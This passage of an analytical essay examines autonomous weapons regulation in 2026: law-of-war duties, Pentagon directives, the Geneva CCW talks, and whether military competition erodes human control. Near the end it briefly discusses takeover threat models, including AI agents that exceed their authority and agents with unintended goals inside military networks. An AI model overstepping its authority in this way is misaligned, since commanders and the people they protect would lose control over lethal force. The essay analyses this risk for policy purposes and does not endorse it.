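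The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, gives a more alarming description. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls autonomous weapons "already a reality" and warns that their users probably won't know whom or what the weapons will strike, or when and where. The descriptions differ partly because the ICRC's definition covers any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, which can include air defences as well as drones that hunt people.

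### Rules for soldiers and their weapons

Product law doesn't cover military robots, but international humanitarian law, the law of war, still governs their use. It requires armed forces to distinguish fighters from civilians and to take precautions to limit civilian harm. They must not launch an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. These duties apply to the people who plan and order attacks, whatever weapon they use.

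No treaty expressly requires a person to approve each strike, and it can be hard to punish anyone when an autonomous weapon makes a mistake. A commander who knowingly sends an unreliable weapon into a crowded town may be guilty of a war crime. But if the weapon passed its tests and then mistook a school bus for an army truck, prosecutors might find nobody who intended the attack or knowingly took the risk. The state could still owe compensation, but the victims would have few ways to collect it.

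A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions also requires countries that have joined it to check whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined but conducts legal reviews as a matter of policy. Each government reviews its own weapons, and none has to publish the results. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to complete legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He also told commanders to weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the weapon. Ten days may be enough to review a device that only shoots down drones, but it would be very little time to review one that had to recognise people.

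The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023. It allows them but requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, so an operator doesn't have to approve every shot. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this step when the military need is urgent.

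These requirements may soon change. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, requires the new version to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) replied in a letter to Hegseth that a rapid update could put American troops and allies at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would protect them if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

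The same order directs agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to restrict how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). A developer could still refuse to sell to the government, but it would find it harder to sell a model for translation, for example, while forbidding its use in weapons.

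The American targeting principles from April say that a person now starts each action, but they foresee "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". They add that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always involved in critical decisions. This doesn't contradict the principles, since the official was talking about the present. The principles also call for clear ethical guidelines on AI but, as NDTV notes, don't provide any.

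### The talks in Geneva

Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 members. In 1995, its members banned a new weapon, lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used it widely. But they decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

There seemed to be some progress in 2026. In August, the ICRC welcomed a draft that it thought captured much of what governments had come to agree on (*Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). In September, nearly 130 countries accepted a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). But in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold, who writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty,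 describes the report adopted that month as heavily watered down.

On 29 October, the General Assembly's disarmament committee called for negotiations on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's resolutions in December, but its resolutions don't bind governments either.

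Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) then proposed that the CCW's review conference in November start negotiating a treaty. They argue that machines make mistakes, that nobody may be accountable for them, and that cheap autonomous weapons will soon be too common to regulate. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict or control, ban those that target people directly, and restrict the rest. The first ban would come closest to the European rule that machines must stay correctable. The second would make it harder for a small group to seize power with robots.

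The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding document. It has long argued that existing law is sufficient and that more precise weapons could spare civilians. Precision can spare civilians only if the software also identifies targets correctly, and armies rarely publish the results that would show whether it does. Russia also says existing law is enough. China says it favours a binding agreement once conditions are right, a position the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde considers deliberately ambiguous.

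The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold says supporters kept weakening their text to win over Russia and the United States. At about two in the morning, the text still provided for negotiating an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had gone. Governments now have two years to elaborate an instrument by consensus, and a group of experts will recommend whether it should be binding.

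Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding agreement remained open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said governments were "pushing the can down the road", according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Nakamitsu is right that a binding agreement is still formally possible, but Russia and the United States can veto any binding text in 2028, and neither has signaled a change of position.

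Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one elsewhere, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties, although the landmine treaty made mines less acceptable even to some countries outside it. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure, and drones have proved far more useful in Ukraine than most generals expected.

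### Will an arms race remove human control?

Warwick predicted that military competition would push armies to give their robots more and more autonomy. Much of what happened in 2026 supports him. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply robots across the American armed forces. The command is still a plan, with a target date of October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. In its targeting principles, the Pentagon gives rivals' progress in AI as a reason for complete autonomy, which is almost exactly Warwick's reasoning.

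The pressure to automate is weaker than it looks at the most important step, letting software choose the targets. By Bondar's figures, 100 remote-controlled drones might make 15 successful attacks, and 100 with autonomous navigation about 75. If a person has already marked the target in those 75 cases, letting software choose it instead would do little more to defeat jamming. It would help mainly where the army has too few pilots, where targets are beyond the range of any communications link, or where attacks come too fast for people to respond. All three situations are common in a large war, so the pressure is real, but it doesn't apply equally to every weapon.

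Commanders also have a reason to resist, because unreliable weapons can kill their own soldiers. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had wrongly classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A Pentagon review later found that the system was largely automatic and that its operators were trained to trust the software, and it recommended giving them more control. Commanders did care about the mistake, but only after the army had relied too heavily on the machine. The authority to say no was also of little use when the crew had so little time to find out that the computer was wrong.

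Self-interest gives an army more reason to protect its own troops than civilians on the other side. Suppose a drone attacks the wrong people once in 100 flights. A commander might refuse to use it near friendly troops but could still send it far behind enemy lines, where it would endanger the other side's civilians but no friendly soldiers. An army close to defeat may also accept errors that harm its own troops.

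Better software would also weaken the argument. If drones became more accurate than tired pilots, commanders worried about their own troops would have a reason to remove the pilots. But accuracy tests might not reveal a flaw that appears only in unfamiliar conditions, or one that an enemy has planted.

So Warwick is probably right that people will approve fewer individual shots, but that doesn't mean commanders will give up the power to choose the mission, limit the area and call the machines back. Generals need armies that follow orders, and even the American order to adopt AI faster requires respect for the chain of command. Competition gives armies a reason to delegate decisions to machines they expect to obey. Warwick's conclusion also requires machines that stop obeying, and the evidence for that comes from the behaviour of AI agents, not from the arms race. Before the Geneva conference,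 Laurent Gisel of the ICRC cited agents that exceed their authority as a reason to regulate weapons urgently.

### Mass harm under human command

Autonomous weapons could kill enormous numbers of people while working as their operators intended. In the past, mass killing has needed many willing participants. One scholar estimates that around 200,000 people took part in the Rwandan genocide of 1994. If a small group released 10,000 drones, each with a 50% chance of killing someone, it could kill about 5,000 people without recruiting anyone else. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty, warns that such weapons are cheap enough to proliferate quickly.

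Such an attack would be an atrocity, but machines would not have overrun humanity, because people would have chosen the victims. People could also end the attack by recalling the drones, defeating the group or waiting for the batteries to run out.

Autonomous weapons might also start fighting that nobody ordered. In May 2010, automated trading helped wipe nearly $1 trillion off American share prices within minutes. Prices recovered after an automatic mechanism paused trading in a key market for five seconds. If two countries' drones responded to each other at similar speed along a disputed border, no such mechanism would pause the fighting. Thousands of people might die before either government understood what had happened. The governments could still order a ceasefire, and their weapons would stop unless the machines had a reason of their own to continue.

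Armed forces could bring a takeover closer if they automated planning and supply as well as shooting. The Pentagon says it is building a network of AI agents to give commanders better information, while keeping people at the centre of every targeting decision. An agent with an unintended goal could do more damage in that network than in a company's test, because commanders might act on its output. The US Army also wants to speed up the introduction of autonomous combat vehicles and supply boats by fiscal year 2028, and to create autonomous units for supply and engineering. People still build, charge, load and repair military robots, including the Ukrainian one that reportedly held its position for 45 days.
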